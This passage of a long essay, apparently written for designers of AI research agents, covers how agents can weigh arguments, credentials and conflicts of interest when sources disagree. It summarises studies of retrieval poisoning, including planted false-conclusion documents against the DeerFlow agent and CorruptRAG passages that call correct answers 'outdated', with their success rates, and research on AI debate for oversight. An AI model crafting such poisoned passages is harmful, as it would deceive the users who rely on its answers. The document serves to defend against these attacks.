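Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which endorsed the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports without them, depending on the model. Telling the agent to treat claims as unverified until corroborated reduced this to 37–57%. Having a second agent check each claim in the finished report reduced it to 20–58%, and using both defences reduced it to 15–62%. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it may have found the planted documents again and believed them. The researchers recommend checking throughout the research instead, but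 didn't test this. It seems worth trying, because an agent that checks a document when first opening it doesn't have to remove the document's claims from its notes later.

### Judging an argument from outside

These checks leave the agent with premises it can't test and an argument that they support the conclusion. Goldman distinguishes two ways such an argument can give a hearer reason to believe its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. In indirect argumentative justification, the hearer treats how well a speaker argues as evidence of how much they know, and therefore of how likely they are to be right.

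An agent can sometimes do part of the direct kind of checking even when it cannot check the premises. In the heat pump example, the corrected figure of 26% doesn't show that the brand is unreliable, because the brand may account for a quarter of the heat pumps in the area. An agent can notice this without access to the firm's records and with hardly any knowledge of heat pumps.

For the indirect kind, Goldman relies on what he calls dialectical superiority. Suppose one expert seems to rebut all the evidence the other offers, while the other never manages to answer the first expert's evidence. A novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good but can see who is offering them. Goldman treats this imbalance as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, which may only show that the expert is a practised debater.

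In the aspartame dispute, the Reuters story includes a rebuttal of this sort, that the French study could not prove aspartame caused the extra cancers. Anyone can raise this objection to any observational study, whether or not the substance is harmful. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it adds little support for "no", even though a simple count of rebuttals would include it. An objection to something specific, such as a failure to record whether participants smoked, would deserve more weight, and the agent could check it in the paper.

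Unanswered objections are also harder to interpret on the web than in a live debate. Two people may have written about the same subject years apart without knowing of each other, in which case the lack of a reply doesn't show that either had no answer. Unlike a juror, an agent can at least search for a reply.

### Polish for sale

Goldman concedes that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who argues that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they did in the time of the sophists and still do in adversarial courts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) goes further. Levy argues that convincing rebuttals show that a speaker knows the issues and argues well, which may be as true of an industry's hired advocate as of a real expert. A well-prepared debater should outshine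 a real expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. Levy thinks disputes about climate change probably persist partly because both sides appear to have good answers.

Language models strengthen this objection, because anyone can now use them to produce a fluent answer to any criticism in seconds. Still, Levy grants that dialectical superiority separates people who know little about an issue from those who know more, so an agent can use it to discard some pages. A good rebuttal mainly helps an agent decide what to check next, so it is more useful if it makes a testable claim. For example, saying that a study's sample was too small is more useful than calling the study "flawed", because the agent can look up the sample size.

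Repeating a refuted claim is harder to hide with polished writing. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) describes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can judge whom to believe about climate change. She says they can find out, for instance, that those who deny it avoid peer review and behave irrationally in the dispute. An agent could check whether an author has repeated a claim for years without answering a published refutation.

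Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo object that Goldman and his successors treat novices as competent and unbiased, when people differ in how well they can assess a message or its source. Language models probably differ in this too, so a designer needs to know what sways the particular model doing the judging.

### What sways a language model

Wan and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this. Besides adding references, they had a model rewrite web paragraphs to sound more objective or more technical, or to include more information. Compared with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end, these changes mostly made no difference or made the paragraph less persuasive. Relevance did help. In every model except GPT-4, the more closely a paragraph resembled the question, the more often the model's answer agreed with it.

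The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the researchers told them to answer yes or no from the two paragraphs supplied, which kept them from using what they already knew. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how open-minded language models are, also objects that the wording of the prompts may have pushed the models towards particular answers.

Around the same time, Aggarwal and colleagues studied generative engine optimisation, which means writing pages so that AI systems cite them. According to *MillStone*, they found that adding statistics and quotations was highly effective at raising a page's rank in AI search. This is compatible with Wan and colleagues' result for scientific references, because Aggarwal and colleagues measured how prominently a page featured in a long answer, while Wan and colleagues measured which side the model took. A page may supply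 many of an answer's words without changing its conclusion. Statistics and quotations are also among the easiest things to check, so an agent that checks them can count made-up ones against the source.

More recent models do seem to respond to style. Zhu and colleagues wrote up each false conclusion in four formats while keeping the standing of the supposed source the same. Agents endorsed the conclusion in 61.0% of reports when it came as a scientific paper, 53.0% as a blog article, 44.0% as a news story and 37.5% as a social media post. Papers had the highest endorsement rate and posts the lowest in all six combinations of agent and model. A document written as a paper probably also contains more detail about methods and results, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from style.

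### A fake rebuttal

An attacker can also fake dialectical superiority. CorruptRAG, the stronger attack in Korn's experiment, does this with a single passage claiming that the correct answer is outdated and that newer data support a different one. The genuine pages don't discuss the false answer, since whoever wrote them had no reason to think of it. An agent that simply counts rebuttals would therefore favor the planted passage, which rebuts the genuine pages without being rebutted itself.

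Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied Reddit comments, introduced the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tried it on 100 questions from each of three standard sets, using a system that read five passages per question. When GPT-4o-mini answered questions from one set, Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 97% of the time if the passage followed a fixed template and 95% if a model had rewritten the template as fluent prose. A single PoisonedRAG text, which doesn't attack the correct answer, succeeded 69% of the time.

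The planted passage often had little competition. In most of the 50 questions the researchers examined, fewer than three of the five passages that the system read without an attack were relevant. Success rates stayed about the same when the system read 30 passages, but many of the extra ones may have been irrelevant too. Weak competition doesn't fully explain the attack's success, because the attack also worked against Korn's simplest design on most questions, even though a good passage was always available there.

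Defences against hidden instructions did not help, because the CorruptRAG passages contain no instructions. A language model that screened passages for attacks caught 95% of prompt injections. It flagged only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages but 20% of harmless text, so its warnings were misleading here. Giving the system additional correct material worked better, but the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

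When a passage calls other sources outdated, an agent can check whether it identifies what changed. The agent can't ignore all such passages, because pages do go out of date and honest corrections look much like false ones. A genuine correction usually identifies the new data or when the answer changed, and the agent can search for either. If the passage mentions only "the latest data", the agent should treat it as another unsupported assertion.

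### A judge and two advocates

A similar choice between rival arguments comes up in AI safety research. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong. An agent that has read only one persuasive page is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

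*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three early studies in which judges were more accurate after hearing two advocates debate than after hearing a single advocate who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advocates, many of the judges' errors arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. In some of this work, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence that the judge lacked. An agent that can open the sources itself will probably gain less from debate.

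In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see the whole task. A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, then acted as critic and endorsed or attacked it. The judge, a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, it made no difference.

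Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge tested the critic's objections. Neither was true where the critic didn't help. For example, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

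Letting the two sides answer each other gave the judges no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement. This matters for Goldman's proposal because dialectical superiority consists of answering the other side. The judges seem to have benefited from particular objections they could verify, not from seeing who argued better. Five pairings are too few to settle this, and rebuttals may matter more on questions where the judge can't verify much.

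In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose questions of that kind. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were several language models and, across five experiments, 507 people without expertise in the subjects. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

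| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One advocate | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people with one advocate, for Gemini 3 Flash and for Claude Sonnet 4 in debate were small enough to be due to chance. Debate helped people, but they ended only 7.6 points above a coin toss. They also started about ten points lower than people who heard one advocate, so they had more room to improve.

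The results for language models are harder to apply to a research agent. Most of the models in the table already knew most of the answers, so they were not really novices. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to start from a false belief about the subject. Among these, Claude Sonnet 4's share of correct answers fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These changes may partly reflect how firmly a model sticks to a role it has been told to play.

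*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that in debates on questions with no agreed answer, judges favoured whoever spoke second when the debaters spoke in turn. An agent comparing two pages should therefore read them in both orders and see whether its verdict changes. The debaters were also more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but their arguments against those beliefs got higher ratings for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. An agent therefore shouldn't treat its rating of an argument's quality as a measure of how likely the conclusion is to be true.

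A designer could use the version of debate that needs the least compute, in which a separate model call acts as critic and lists the weakest points in a source's case, and the agent tests each one with its own tools. One round is probably enough. Elasky and colleagues advise first measuring whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising mistakes on the kind of task in question. The designer should also check the agent's logs to see whether it tests the objections or only repeats them.

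## Identity and credentials

Once an agent has tested what it can and read the arguments, it can ask who is making the claim. A professor's statement about her own subject usually deserves more weight than a stranger's, provided she really made it. The agent therefore has to find out whether a credential makes its holder more reliable on the topic, and whether the speaker holds it. These two things are easy to confuse because a byline such as "by Dr Jane Smith, cardiologist" seems to settle both.

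### What a credential is evidence of

Goldman treats credentials, such as degrees, professional accreditations and posts at known institutions, as evidence that established experts in a field have approved somebody's training or competence. He assumes they approve candidates who have mastered the methods they consider fundamental and who accept what they take to be the basic facts. A credential therefore shows that its holder agrees with the people who granted it, but leaves open who has vouched for those people. A genuine diploma in astrology, for example, shows only that the holder has learned what astrologers teach.

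Elizabeth Anderson puts more weight on credentials than Goldman does. The criteria for laypeople in her *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) include a ranking of expertise. Combining the accounts by Levy and by the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, it runs roughly like this, from bottom to top:

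1. Laypeople and holders of bogus degrees.
2. People with a first degree, then a master's, then a doctorate, including researchers in related fields.
3. Active researchers in the field itself.
4. Researchers whose colleagues often cite them, or who win major grants.
5. Leaders of the field, who have produced a consensus or opened up a new area of study, and who often hold high honours.

An agent can look up most of this in a few searches. The upper levels are particularly useful because they reflect what somebody is doing now, whereas a degree shows what they could do when they earned it. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Citation counts can mislead too, since researchers often cite controversial papers and literature surveys.

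A credential is also weak evidence of expertise outside its subject. Levy discusses epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field judges a question in another. A specialist in how viruses evolve, for instance, will usually lack the training to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. In the German dispute over nitrogen oxides, both men on the talk show were professors, so that title could not help anyone choose between them. The lung specialist had written a textbook on lung medicine, and 113 people, mostly doctors, had co-signed his paper. But only his opponent had done research on nitrogen oxides, so Anderson's ranking puts the opponent higher.

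The boundaries of a field aren't always clear. The physicist William Happer denies that people are causing climate change, and another philosopher classed him as a trespasser. Levy points out that climate science draws on physics, so being a physicist doesn't settle whether Happer is outside his field. An agent can partly avoid this problem by looking at people's publications instead of their job titles. For example, whether someone has done research on nitrogen oxides is a more useful question than whether they are a doctor, and usually an easier one to answer.

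### Whether the speaker really holds it

When impostors are common, an agent gains more from confirming who wrote a page than from finding a page with a more eminent name on it. Suppose a page makes a claim about a heart drug and names a cardiologist as its author. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of such bylines are genuine, that cardiologists are right about claims of this kind 85% of the time, and that impostors are right 30% of the time. The claim then has a 63% chance of being true (60% of 85% plus 40% of 30%). If the page named a more eminent cardiologist, who was right 95% of the time, the chance would rise only to 69%. Proof that the original byline was genuine would raise it to 85%.

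Finding the cardiologist's name in the hospital's directory is good evidence that the byline is genuine only if an impostor would have invented the name. If the directory lists 90% of the hospital's real cardiologists, and an invented name matches an entry only 2% of the time, a match raises the chance that the byline is genuine from 60% to about 99%. But if an impostor would use a real cardiologist's name, a match is equally likely whether or not that cardiologist wrote the page, so the chance stays at 60%. The agent therefore needs evidence that connects the person to this particular page, such as a copy of the article on the hospital's own site.

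Some signs of identity are harder to fake than others. Anyone can add a false byline or write "according to the *New England Journal of Medicine*" for free. A web domain costs a little money, but anyone can register one that resembles a well-known name, or buy an old one after its owner lets it lapse. Attackers can also break into a real one, as the airline scammers did. An entry in a register shows that somebody met its requirements, so the agent has to know those requirements. A medical register normally lists people with a licence to practise, while a company register may show little more than that somebody filed the forms. Similarly, a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry, shows that someone registered a document, not that anyone reviewed it.

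A digital signature is harder to fake. The publisher keeps a secret key and shares a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the text to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signer had the secret key and that nobody has changed the text since. A provenance signature does the same for a record of a file's origin and edits. An attacker can still steal the secret key, or set up a publisher with a similar name and sign correctly with its own key. The agent therefore needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the page it is checking. It also has to check the signature before converting the page to plain text, because the conversion changes the signed characters.

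Even a perfect signature shows only where a statement came from. If a trade association declared its product safe, a signature would confirm the source, which nobody doubted, but not the product's safety.

### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers spend very little time on an unfamiliar source when judging it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Participants thought aloud and could leave a site to search for anything they liked.

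In one task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles about bullying. One was on the website of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was on the site of the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. The College did not pretend to be the Academy, and its site openly stated its positions on marriage and abortion. Participants had to find out how much authority the College had.

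The researchers gave two points for a specific and correct description of an organisation, one for a vague or undecided answer, and none for a wrong conclusion, such as judging both organisations equally trustworthy.

| Group | Average score, College | Average score, Academy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both sites were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

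The historians and students tended to stay on a site and look for signs of quality there, such as its logo and domain name. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* suggests that historians may have been easy to fool because they are used to scholarly publishing, where several safeguards keep citations honest. An unfamiliar website has none of these safeguards. The fact-checkers instead opened new tabs to find out what others said about a site, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One of them left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for its name and read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper and advocacy-group reports. He did not return to the article for more than a minute. Wineburg told Education Week (2021) that fact-checkers return to a site only if it checks out.

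In *Amer Coll Peds criticism of Stanford study* (2023), the College objects that the study's fact-checkers ignored the text and collected opinions from the internet, that the researchers were biased, and that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The last objection is out of date, since *Teachers College Record* published a version by McGrew and Wineburg (2019), *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*. The first has some merit. The researchers had decided which organisation deserved more trust, so the scores measure whether people discovered its standing, not whether they could tell if its article was accurate. But a reader who cannot judge the article does need to find out the organisation's standing. The groups were also small, and the fact-checkers were professionals, so the study can't show how much the method alone would help somebody else.

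An agent can follow the same method with a few additions:

1. Search for the author and the publisher by name, without reusing the page's own wording, and set aside results that they control.
2. Find the site of whoever issued the credential through a separate search, not through a link on the page, and confirm the credential there.
3. Check the issuer as well. Scientific American gives this advice about doctors on medical websites, since a degree is worth no more than the institution behind it.
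4. Look for evidence that the person or institution made this particular statement. If the page cites a journal article, the journal's own site should list it.

Someone who plants a page can also plant others that praise its author, and anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the agent should prefer descriptions of the author that the author could not easily have written or changed. Honest authors with no public profile will fail some of the checks, so finding nothing about an author should count only slightly against them.

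The agent should also check that a respected source isn't just repeating a weaker one. Wineburg and McGrew describe a Virginia history textbook for nine-year-olds that claimed thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy, including two battalions under Stonewall Jackson. No evidence supports this. The textbook's author had done her research online, and her sources included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans. Readers would have seen a schoolbook as the source, but the group that supplied the claim was a better guide to its reliability.

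### How language models judge authority

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five fairly small open models can already identify which sources deserve trust, using a set of 10,000 web domains. It compared the models' rankings with PageRank, a Google measure that rates a site highly if other highly rated sites link to it. The best model reached a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

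Showing the models some text from each site often made them worse. When they scored a list of ten domains at once, the correlation for the largest model fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and for a smaller one from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues think the text drew attention to surface features such as fluency. Text did help with pairs of sites that had similar PageRanks, where it raised the largest model's accuracy from 37% to 73% in one version of the test. But 37% is worse than chance, so there may be something odd about these pairs or how the models answered.

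The researchers then collected 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. Without filtering, the models answered 51–58% correctly, hardly better than guessing. When the models first picked the most authoritative pages, judging by the web address alone, they answered 63–77% correctly. Picking the most relevant pages instead made four of the five models less accurate than no filtering.

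That is a large benefit for a step that takes little effort, but the test conditions favored it. The researchers chose subjects on which obscure sites often give wrong answers, and mixed obscure sites with prominent ones. Nobody was trying to deceive the models. Because PageRank measures prominence, it may also underrate a specialist blog that experts respect, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

Models also favour some sources when nobody has asked them to judge authority. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different sources attached. Many of the models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred certain sources. Some of these preferences were sensible, because the models took some account of whether a source's credentials fit the subject.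 On average, they chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% of the time when it was about computer vision.

Models handled other credentials less well. They generally preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of citations, but often judged a source differently when its age was given as a founding year rather than a number of years. They also treated the same source differently under different names. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service to other sources 80% of the time when it appeared under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model that can fail to recognise a real source under another name may also accept a false source under a similar one, and Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit this.

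Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, looked for such preferences in agents that ran their own searches for products, hotels and academic papers. Their 12 models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna. They compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and counted only the cases where an agent chose one result and not the other. The typical agent picked the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a source the model preferred and the better one came from a source it avoided. The rate was 19% when both sources were neutral and 2% when the better result came from the preferred source and the worse one from the avoided source.

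This may be rational, because another model had judged the results from their titles and short extracts, and a buyer may learn something from a site's reputation that it can't learn from an extract. But the label also had an effect of its own. The same result did better in every model and subject area when the researchers relabelled it with a preferred source, and an attacker can change a label too.

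The two studies disagree about the remedy. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore their preferences mostly didn't work, while Song and colleagues reduced the preferences with a prompt that countered the model's preconceptions, and also by supplying missing information about the items. The difference may come from the models or from the prompts. A designer could avoid relying on either remedy by using one model call to assess the text with all source names removed and another to assess the source without seeing the text. The agent would then combine the results explicitly. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but it would prevent fluent writing from making a publisher seem more authoritative, and a famous name from making a weak argument seem stronger.

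False attributions can even make a model give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answers correctly. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then showed it a passage that supported a wrong answer and supposedly came from a particular source. Across four open models, accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 75% and 88%, depending on the model and how well it answered questions about related facts. For Qwen3, the one model examined more closely, accuracy was lower when the passage was attributed to a blog, an academic paper or a famous news outlet than when it was attributed to a less credible source such as a friend.

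Asking Qwen3 to reason before answering reduced its accuracy from 75–85% to 59–66%, while asking it to reconsider its first answer raised accuracy to 84–90%. Reconsidering therefore seems worth the small extra effort, but it would be safer to keep the false attribution from having any effect. An agent can do this by treating a claim introduced with "a study in a leading journal found" as anonymous until it has found the study on the journal's site.

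### Real credentials on both sides

Long-running disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on each side. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who sided with the campaign to cast doubt on climate science, and Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology and whose credentials opponents of COVID vaccines like to cite. Such campaigns also set up their own institutions and award their own prizes. They don't need to issue degrees, because some people with real degrees are always willing to help. Levy thinks each side respects credentials from the institutions it trusts, so people who trust the wrong institutions can't discover their mistake by checking credentials.

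Anderson's ranking partly answers this. Seitz was a solid-state physicist, and the presidency of a scientific academy doesn't make somebody an active climate researcher. The agent can also consider how easily a campaign could have found such a person. If a field has 10,000 researchers and only one in 200 rejects a true claim, 50 qualified people could still argue against it, and a campaign needs only one or two. An agent that finds one therefore learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true, since it would probably have found one either way. The opinion of a researcher picked at random from the field would be much better evidence.

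South Africa's government made this mistake in 1999, when President Thabo Mbeki decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, citing a large scientific literature on its dangers. Papers critical of the drug existed, and some of the critics had academic credentials. But according to Jon Kåre Time, the Cardiff University sociologist Harry Collins thinks anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most of these papers were out of date and that such papers had become very rare. A leading critic had also claimed that nobody had ever proved HIV existed. A person without medical training could have noticed either fact, and an agent could run the same search in seconds.

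Levy would reply that dissenters can explain their rarity by saying that journals and funders shut them out, and that a layperson can't tell whether this is true. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to settle such a dispute from credentials alone. But such disputes are unrepresentative, because they are the ones that easy checks have failed to resolve. Most of what an agent reads presents a choice more like the one on the German talk show, where a short search would have helped.

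## Interests and biases

An expert with real and relevant credentials may still have a reason to prefer one answer. If two people contradict each other and only one of them has a reason to lie, Goldman thinks a hearer with nothing else to go on should trust the other. An interest can also distort honest testimony. Goldman mentions an expert witness who regularly works for the defence in a certain type of lawsuit. Her reputation with defence lawyers depends on her performance in the current trial, so she gains by testifying strongly, though she may sincerely believe everything she says.

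A sincere person with a stake in the answer may make false claims nearly as often as a liar, so establishing that a speaker is honest isn't enough.

### What sponsored studies conclude

Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues compared published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

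*Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in nutrition research. The review covered 500 studies from 2014 to 2023 on how eating meat affects health, and the reviewers classified each conclusion before finding out who was behind the study. Of the 63 studies funded by the meat industry, 47 (75%) reached a conclusion favourable to meat and only one reached an unfavourable conclusion. Among independently funded studies, 10% were favourable and 61% unfavourable. All 16 studies with an author from the industry or an organisation friendly to it were favourable.

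These gaps probably exaggerate how much money changes the answer to a given question, because sponsors also choose the questions. A meat producer might pay for research on iron deficiency and a cancer charity for research on bowel cancer, and both could report their findings accurately. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, reduced this problem by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which pools studies of similar treatments. In preliminary results from about a fifth of their data, commercial funding made treatments look modestly better, by roughly 10% when measured as a ratio of odds.

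Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers on drug and device studies, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. They did no worse than other studies on most standard checks for bias, so those checks may miss some of a sponsor's influence. An agent should therefore discount a sponsor's conclusions more heavily than its numbers, and read the results for itself. It should also check what the study compared, since an otherwise sound trial can make a new drug look good by testing it against a weak alternative.

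A research agent usually can't check a study's design, data and reporting completely, so it can use the sponsor's name as a rough guide to problems it may have missed. The name would add little if the agent could check everything. Some researchers dispute that funding biases research. In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism and that industry influence isn't a distinct form of bias. An agent can use a correlation without knowing its cause, but the pattern isn't uniform. In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, the main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

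### Findings against the sponsor's interest

Suppose a well-run study correctly judges whether a product is safe 75% of the time. An independent team publishes whatever it finds, but a sponsor turns four out of five unfavourable verdicts into favourable ones, for instance by changing the comparison or rewriting the conclusion. The last column of the table gives the probability that an agent starting at even odds should assign to the product being safe.

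| Published verdict | How often, if safe | How often, if unsafe | Probability of safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent team: "safe" | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Independent team: "unsafe" | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Sponsor: "safe" | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Sponsor: "unsafe" | 5% | 15% | 25% |

The sponsor's favourable verdict is almost no evidence that the product is safe. Its unfavourable verdict is rare but is as strong as an independent team's, because the sponsor removed the same share of such verdicts whether or not the product was safe. If real dangers are harder to explain away than false alarms, the sponsor's unfavourable verdict is even stronger than the independent team's. An agent that ignored sponsored research would lose some of the best evidence available.

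Sponsors can also withhold studies. A sponsor that runs five will have at least one good result to publish 99.9% of the time if the product is safe and 76% of the time if it isn't. If it publishes just one good result, that study raises the probability of safety to only 57%. An agent can look in trial registers for unpublished studies and check whether the sponsor had the power to withhold them. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* covers 82 trials. The results favoured the drug in 81% of those where the funder controlled the data and publication, and in 63% of the others. With so few trials, some of that gap may be due to chance.

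### When every expert has a stake

Comparing interests works best when one expert has a stake and the other doesn't. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, thinks philosophers have underestimated how often this is not the case. In what he calls strategic expertise contexts, the hearer knows that the expert knows more and that the two have interests different enough to give some reason for doubt. People are in this position with mechanics, lawyers, dentists and politicians. Knowing that dentists earn money from treatment doesn't help a patient choose between two of them.

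Sometimes money would sway only some experts, but the hearer can't tell which. Suppose honest dentists recommend a crown to 90% of patients who need one and 10% of those who don't, while a third of all dentists recommend one to everybody. If a patient starts at even odds and is told to get a crown, they can be 90% sure they need it if they know the dentist is honest, but only 70% sure if they don't know. If the dentist says the tooth is fine, the dentist must be honest, so the patient can be 90% sure they don't need a crown. The patient can therefore learn from advice that costs the adviser money without first having to work out which advisers are honest.

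Guerrero concludes that hearers in these contexts have no default right to believe what experts tell them and must investigate first. He would give no weight to a claim that the speaker makes only because somebody is paying for it, if the payer would want people to believe it whether or not it was true. Most cases are less clear. For example, experts also want fame and influence, and being right is sometimes the best way to become famous.

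An agent can also look for experts who will suffer if they are wrong. Guerrero recalls a story about Chinese airline officials who had to prepare their computers for the year 2000 and were on a plane at midnight when it began. An agent might look for a guarantee or a refund policy, but these count for little unless customers can enforce them, since a fake shop can offer a lifetime guarantee for nothing.

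### Accusations on both sides

Levy objects that in the disputes where people most need this cue, each side accuses the other of bias. Critics of climate science have financial backers, but they reply that climate scientists live on grants. Levy doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but thinks a novice can't establish that they aren't. Many scientists' salaries depend on winning the next grant, and scientists also care about prestige. Levy adds that the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work, makes sense only if scientists often care about things other than truth.

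A common argument is that anyone who disproved the consensus on climate change would be richly rewarded. Levy replies that a dissenter would need many years and the help of other laboratories to gather the evidence, and would struggle to get funding or that help.

Levy is right that finding a motive on each side settles nothing, but an agent can ask more narrowly whether a speaker would have lost income by reaching the opposite conclusion. A trade association would be unlikely to keep a spokesperson who called its product dangerous. A researcher on a public grant needs to publish, but usually doesn't need to reach a particular conclusion. The meat studies show this difference. Independently funded studies reached favourable, mixed and unfavourable conclusions in substantial numbers, while the industry's own research was unfavourable only once.

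When the evidence is overwhelming, honest researchers agree as closely as biased ones would, so the agent can't use close agreement to detect bias. On climate change, for example, it needs other cues. It can at least avoid treating an accusation of bias as evidence of bias. Anyone can claim that a rival is paying a critic, so the agent should count only payments or jobs that it has confirmed.

### Bias across a field

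Goldman considers field-wide biases more significant than individual financial interests, partly because novices find them harder to see. If a field excludes people with certain viewpoints, its members may fail to collect some kinds of evidence or to appreciate their importance. Researchers whose field competes with neighbouring fields for money may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, or hold their own field's findings to lower standards. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had much less expertise than their many credentials suggested.

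When a whole field shares a bias, several cues fail together, because the people who grant the credentials, review the papers and agree with the author all have that bias. Guerrero notes that a consensus eases worries about money only if the experts don't all have the same incentives. An agent should therefore look for a competent judge who would gain from a different answer. For a costly treatment, that might be an insurer, which saves money if the treatment turns out to be useless. If the insurer agrees to pay anyway, that is evidence the treatment works, because the decision goes against the insurer's interest.

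The pressure to publish mostly pushes researchers towards striking results, whichever conclusion those results support. A study that finds no effect therefore also goes against its authors' interests, and it deserves extra weight if it was large enough to have detected one.

### Looking for an interest

An agent can ask four questions about a claim that matters to its answer:

1. Who paid for it? *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, tells authors to name all funders and describe what each did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers trial protocols, points out that support can also take the form of free drugs, statistical analysis or medical writers. The agent should look up the authors' employers too.
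2. Who gains if people believe it? A competitor may gain from criticism as much as a manufacturer does from praise.
3. Does the page sell what it recommends, or earn a commission from its links?
4. Would the speaker have preferred to say the opposite?

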